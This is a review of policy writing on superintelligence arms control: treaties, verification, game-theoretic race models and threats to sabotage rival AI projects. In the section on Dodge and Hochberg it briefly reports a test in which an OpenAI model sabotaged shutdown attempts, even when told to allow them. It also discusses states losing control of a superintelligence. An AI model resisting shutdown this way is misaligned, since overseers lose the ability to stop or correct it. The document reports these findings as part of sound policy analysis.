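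In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. They argue that the danger would still outweigh the advantage, because anything powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten the government that built it. They think verification is promising because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres, which satellites can see. Ordinary AI has too many military and civilian uses for a treaty to cover it all, but a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from civilian work, and no economy would yet depend on it.

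That advantage could disappear as training requires less computation. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if training needed much less computation or if developers could spread it over many sites. Their argument is therefore strongest for a treaty signed early, or for one that also slows research.

Katzke and Futerman are less consistent about suspicion than their conclusion suggests. Under the payoffs they use to illustrate the trust dilemma, cooperating is the better choice up to an 8/9 chance that the other side will cheat. In another example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman say that a government concerned only with its own survival would build. A 20% suspicion is enough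 because the example leaves out the war and the damage to democracy that they expect from a race, so their case depends on governments taking those dangers seriously too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. If either chooses the faster pace, both face the added risk. The report does not assume a particular value for winning the race.

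Suppose the first country to build AGI gets a payoff of 10 and the second gets 2. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that speeds up alone has a 70% chance, so speeding up raises its expected payoff by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the shared risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries speed up. If the risk lowers it by more, both prefer the normal pace as long as they trust each other.

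Either way, a country that expects its rival to speed up will do the same, because it faces the shared risk regardless and matching its rival restores its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much suspicion restraint could survive, but their payoffs imply that restraint fails once a country puts the chance that its rival will speed up above 1 − 1.6/*c*, where *c* is the payoff lost to the shared risk. That limit is 20% if *c* is 2 and 60% if *c* is 4.

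Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Ordinary AI earns money until then, so restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the normal pace earns more. Suppose the gain from speeding up exceeds the harm from the shared risk by 0.6, and each country must keep its initial pace. The normal pace then has to earn about 0.07 more per round than speeding up alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, and 0.6 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems to get closer. It may be unrealistic to expect the slower country to earn more at all.

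The report concludes that incentives will continue to favour speed until countries share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's promises. This is less pessimistic than the report's title, because it implies that both conditions could be met. The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. It compares a fast race with a slower one, so it has little direct bearing on a treaty that would stop both.

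### The case against any treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) treat advanced AI as worth having and the race to build it as unavoidable. They believe that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that advanced AI will help decide which one prevails. They argue that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat, because American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that China would also gain from a slowdown because it is behind.

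Dodge and Hochberg support their concern about secret cheating with the examples of Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. The secret Soviet germ programme is a strong example, but the treaty it violated, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors. The German case supports them less, because the other governments knew about the violations, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, and lacked the will to enforce the treaty. The INF Treaty, which did have inspectors, fared better, although the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

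Even a government that would like to cheat may comply if it expects its rival to catch it in time. Dodge and Hochberg's second argument, that nobody could verify an AI treaty, is therefore the more important one. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal document, a fraudulent email or the design of a protein without any visible change. They also say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent do not lend themselves to inspections or limits. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

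The point about uses is correct, and a treaty that allowed advanced models but banned their military use would fail because of it. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by limiting how developers make new models, whatever the models are for. Whether inspectors could verify that limit depends on chips, and here Dodge and Hochberg have some evidence. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services.

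But this evidence also counts against their own policy, which is to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled workers while the United States moves as fast as possible. They cite estimates that Western control over these supplies might last five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it last ten. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can already do some of the tracking a treaty would require. A treaty would still be harder to verify, because inspectors would also have to find chips made in China.

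Dodge and Hochberg say little about the danger superintelligence would pose to whoever builds it first. They mention a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was clearly instructed to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, whereas Scher and colleagues would take it as a reason to stop building it. Better inspections might answer some of Dodge and Hochberg's objections, but they would not settle this disagreement.

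### Warning without a limit

Daley considers a weaker agreement under which the United States and China could continue development but would have to declare every training run above an agreed size in advance and let monitors observe it. Chip operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips. The 1936 naval treaty similarly required advance notice of new battleships.

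Such a deal would lengthen warning time, and neither country would have to prepare for the worst just because it could not see what the other was doing. It would not be a threshold ban, because it would not forbid any capability, but it could leave behind a monitoring system that a later ban could use.

Daley says that the bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. If superintelligence would give its first owner permanent dominance, the country behind would welcome warnings, but the leader would give up part of its advantage by providing them. The proposal is therefore most realistic for capabilities of moderate strategic value, as battleships were, and least realistic for those of very high value, which is the case that worries Scher and colleagues most.

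Monitoring could also make the transparency–security trade-off worse over time. Even a simple record of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, and better AI could extract more from old records. Daley describes the likely result as a loop:

1. A country that fears spying limits what it shares.
2. Its rival is left less certain that it is complying.
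3. Opponents of the deal use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

One proposal is to use monitoring systems that would let the inspected country check exactly what the systems collected and passed on. Some information would still leak, and no one knows whether such a system would work against a determined government.

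How much remaining doubt to accept is a political judgement that no technical test can settle. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI treaty would raise similar questions about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run gives no useful warning if somebody has already copied the finished model.

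In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which does not oblige either government to limit anything. The agreement is closest to the preparatory steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, such as hotlines and common standards for testing models. Even Daley's deal would require the two governments to agree on a size of training run and a response to violations, obtain records from chip operators, and set up a joint body to examine those records. The MIRI treaty would require all of that, plus a ban on large training runs and controls on research.

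Daley suggests that experts from both countries start testing monitoring methods before their governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the 1996 treaty. He thinks an AI version would have to move much faster.

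## Threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project behind it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

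Under MAIM, a state holds back because it expects an attack if it does not, whereas parties to a treaty hold back partly because they trust one another to comply.

### The logic of the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument in reply to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger anyway.
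2. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disable it, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile supply of chips, and companies with weak security.
4. They would begin with small covert acts and escalate if the project continued, which would give its owner several chances to stop.
5. A government that foresees all this will not make the bid.

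A credible threat of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by making it less rewarding to cross alone. In the worked example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 10, so restraint failed at any level of suspicion once crossing alone was worth 11. Suppose rivals have a 50% chance of disabling a project, and a disabled project leaves its owner with 3. Crossing alone is then worth 7 on average, and a party will hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is above 3/7, or about 43%.

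Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. To make these threats less dangerous, they want states to:

- explain which projects they would attack and how they would escalate
- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid protecting data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation
- let rivals check what large data centres are doing, at first through spying and later through agreed inspections.

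*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, compares threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project with the way the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. But the American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built a bomb and the United States did not attack to prevent it, so it is a precedent for matching a rival's capability rather than sabotaging its project.

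### Could a rival tell how close a project was?

A state that misjudges its rival's progress may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that both mistakes are likely. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Conversely, a large stock of chips might be for an ordinary cloud computing service.

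Arnold adds that work on superintelligence will probably be spread over many laboratories, and that a state close to success would have good reason to release false information understating its progress. Spying could itself raise tensions, because an agent checking on a rival's project looks much like one stealing its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work when visibility is poor, because the threat deters only if the attacker can find the right target in time.

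In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney points out that China might not notice a very fast American advance until it is too late, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM therefore fits best if the last stage of progress toward superintelligence takes months or a few years.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

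MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly, which keeps the leader ahead if both sides are slowed equally.

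MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens it with further harm. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 10 and giving up at 0, and would lose 1 in wasted effort if its attempt failed. The state will try unless sabotage has more than a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of stopping it. If its rivals would also attack other things it values, so that it would lose 10 by failing, a 50% chance is enough. MIRI thinks rivals would probably have to threaten this wider damage, which makes a war harder to avoid.

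*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), objected that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by letting a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that carries on, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. If it continued despite small attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn how hostile it was. These benefits would be real, but much smaller than the benefit of preventing the bid for superintelligence.

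### Would leaders risk a war?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims. He takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, and gives his own estimate for each claim:

| Claim | Chance that it holds if the earlier ones do |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
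| China will attack, and delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States will back down | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a delay of that length, so by his figures the chance of the delay is at least 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way.

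Fear of retaliation might stop China from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a 2018 American policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to argue that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. If they are right, the same threat might deter China from a cyberattack on American data centres, which is one of the milder steps in their own plan.

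Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China and Russia, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The attacks on Iran ended inspections of its enrichment plants, and a second war followed within a year.

The United States might refuse to back down even if China attacked. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so American leaders could think it was bluffing. Gradual escalation might convince them, but they could also respond to each step by escalating too. A compromise would be easier if China offered to limit its own AI too. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have little reason to stop.

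A rival with a weak AI industry may be more dangerous than a close competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting other countries' projects or stealing their models.

### Exposed or protected data centres

A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres, move them underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protection would also take time and money away from research, and rivals would treat it as evidence of hostile intent. This argument will weaken if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

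Two proposals from 2026 recommend more protection. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. It also suggests that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, keep up with its rivals in AI, and prepare the rest of society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller, also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

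Mazarr argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on weapons that could survive an attack, so neither side gained by striking first. MAIM would require each side to stay ready to strike first and to leave its own projects exposed.

Whether protection is safer depends on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks new discoveries would often take years to produce practical advantages. In that case, a state that fell behind would have time to respond without attacking. But if one project could produce a decisive advantage within months, protecting it would leave rivals with no way to stop it. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act on a belief in sudden change even if it were wrong, but he does not think either government held that belief when he wrote.

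### Why a vague threshold is dangerous

States often leave their threats vague. The United States does not say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, and NATO countries do not say exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft. Vagueness can deter a rival from going as far as it can without triggering a response. But in these cases the threatening state can wait for something visible, such as an invasion. Under MAIM it has to act before the rival succeeds, and it may not know what should trigger its response.

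The leader can add computing power and automate research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing". Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, had trouble defining dangerously fast progress, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less about those models.

The watching state must then weigh the risk of striking too early against the risk of striking too late. Suppose a strike would do it 4 units of harm, whether or not the project was dangerous, and a successful bid for dominance by its rival would do it 10. It can strike now or wait a month for better information. During that month, a real bid may advance too far to stop, or new evidence may show that the project is harmless. If neither happens, the state strikes at the end of the month.

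Suppose a state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence. It also thinks that, over the next month, a real bid has a 5% chance of getting out of reach and a harmless project has a 50% chance of being cleared. If the state waits, it has a 3% chance of losing 10 and a 77% chance of losing 4 by striking later, for an expected loss of 3.38. This is less than the loss of 4 from striking now, so the state waits. If a real bid has a 25% chance of getting out of reach, the expected loss from waiting rises to 4.10, and the state strikes at once.

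In general, it strikes at once if it puts the chance of a bid above 2*q*/(2*q* + 3*h*), where *h* is the chance that a real bid gets away and *q* is the chance that new evidence clears a harmless project:

| Chance that a real bid gets away (*h*) | Chance that evidence clears a harmless project (*q*) | The state strikes at once if it puts the chance of a bid above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 87% |
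| 25% | 50% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% | 71% |

A vague threshold raises *h*, because a state that does not know when a project becomes unstoppable cannot be confident that it has another month to act. Poor information lowers *q*. Either change makes an attack on a harmless project more likely.

The leader can also anticipate an early strike, which would give it a reason to hurry, hide its work or attack first. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which each side fears that the other will strike out of the same fear.

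### Where to draw a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. A state could threaten sabotage if it found a huge fleet of AI agents doing this. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the critical capabilities.

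MIRI objects that automated research would be a very late signal. It would also develop gradually from the help that AI already gives researchers. The other capabilities pose a similar problem, because general improvements to a model often bring several of them at once.

MIRI would instead deter the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The main proposals compare as follows:

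| Red line | How a rival might detect a violation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems doing AI research without people | Spying, or inspections of how data centres use their chips | It leaves little warning time and has no sharp beginning |
| Expert-level virology or cyberattack | Tests of models, if the rival has access | Ordinary progress in AI may cross it |
| Large concentrations of computing power | Satellite images, electricity use and chip records | It would also prevent much useful AI |
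| Production of advanced chips | Monitoring of chip factories | It would also prevent useful AI, and existing chips would remain |

Limits on chips and computing power would leave more warning time, but they seem harder to enforce by threat alone. A government willing to risk war to stop an imminent superintelligence might not risk it over a data centre that could be years from producing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can begin without precise red lines. They expect talks to clarify the lines, and say that if talks fail, a small attack can show a rival that it has gone too far. This would be risky, because the rival might mistake the attack for the start of a war.

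*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail on a larger scale, and the rival would have strong reason to resist.

### Accept, agree or threaten

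A state that expects a rival to cross first can accept this, seek an agreement or threaten force:

| | What has to go right | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | The leader's advantage stays small, or it uses its power with restraint | The leader dominates other states or loses control of its system |
| **Agree** | Both sides prefer a halt and can verify it | One side builds superintelligence in secret |
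| **Threaten force** | The state picks the right moment, its sabotage works, and its rival backs down | The two sides go to war, perhaps over a harmless project |

Great powers have sometimes accepted a loss of advantage. The United States let the Soviet Union acquire atomic and hydrogen bombs, and Britain gave way to the United States as the leading Western power without a war. China might accept being second in AI if it expected to catch up quickly. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind and could very likely steal an American model. They also doubted that superintelligence would necessarily defeat well-protected nuclear forces. But catching up would not protect China if American developers built a system they could not control.

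An agreement deals with both dangers, because neither side would build the system, but a rival that is far ahead may refuse one. A government can threaten sabotage without the rival's consent, though threats probably only delay the project. The delay is useful if governments use it to do safety research or reach an agreement.

Delaney thinks that the choice between MAIM and an American race depends largely on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how much one values a future shared with China. People who think safety is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. But that risk would be hard to limit, given the evidence about detection. An agreement that both sides can verify would be better, and if superintelligence is likely to arrive gradually, accepting a rival's project would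 be safer than using force against it.

### A threat behind a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja present threats as a path to a treaty. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The critics at MIRI partly agree, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues keeps sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

A threat of sabotage could supply the penalty that a treaty needs to deter cheating. But it would also worsen the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors' records of where a country keeps its AI chips could be used to choose targets. A government that has openly planned to attack its rival's data centres should expect the rival to be less willing to open them to inspection.

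The effect of a sabotage threat depends on its wording and timing. If two states first agree to declare every large group of chips, and then threaten to sabotage only undeclared ones, a state that complies has little to fear, and both know what would count as a violation. A general threat against any "bid for dominance", made before any agreement, gives even a cautious state a reason to hide its work.

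Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, considers a treaty unwise because software and training data are so easy to hide that reliable verification is nearly impossible. If so, sabotage would be unreliable too, because a saboteur needs much the same information as an inspector but has no right to enter the site.

A threat of sabotage could help enforce a treaty with visible limits, but it would be a poor replacement for one. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can build a more verifiable system. Those years would help only if the threat had not already made the most dangerous projects secret.
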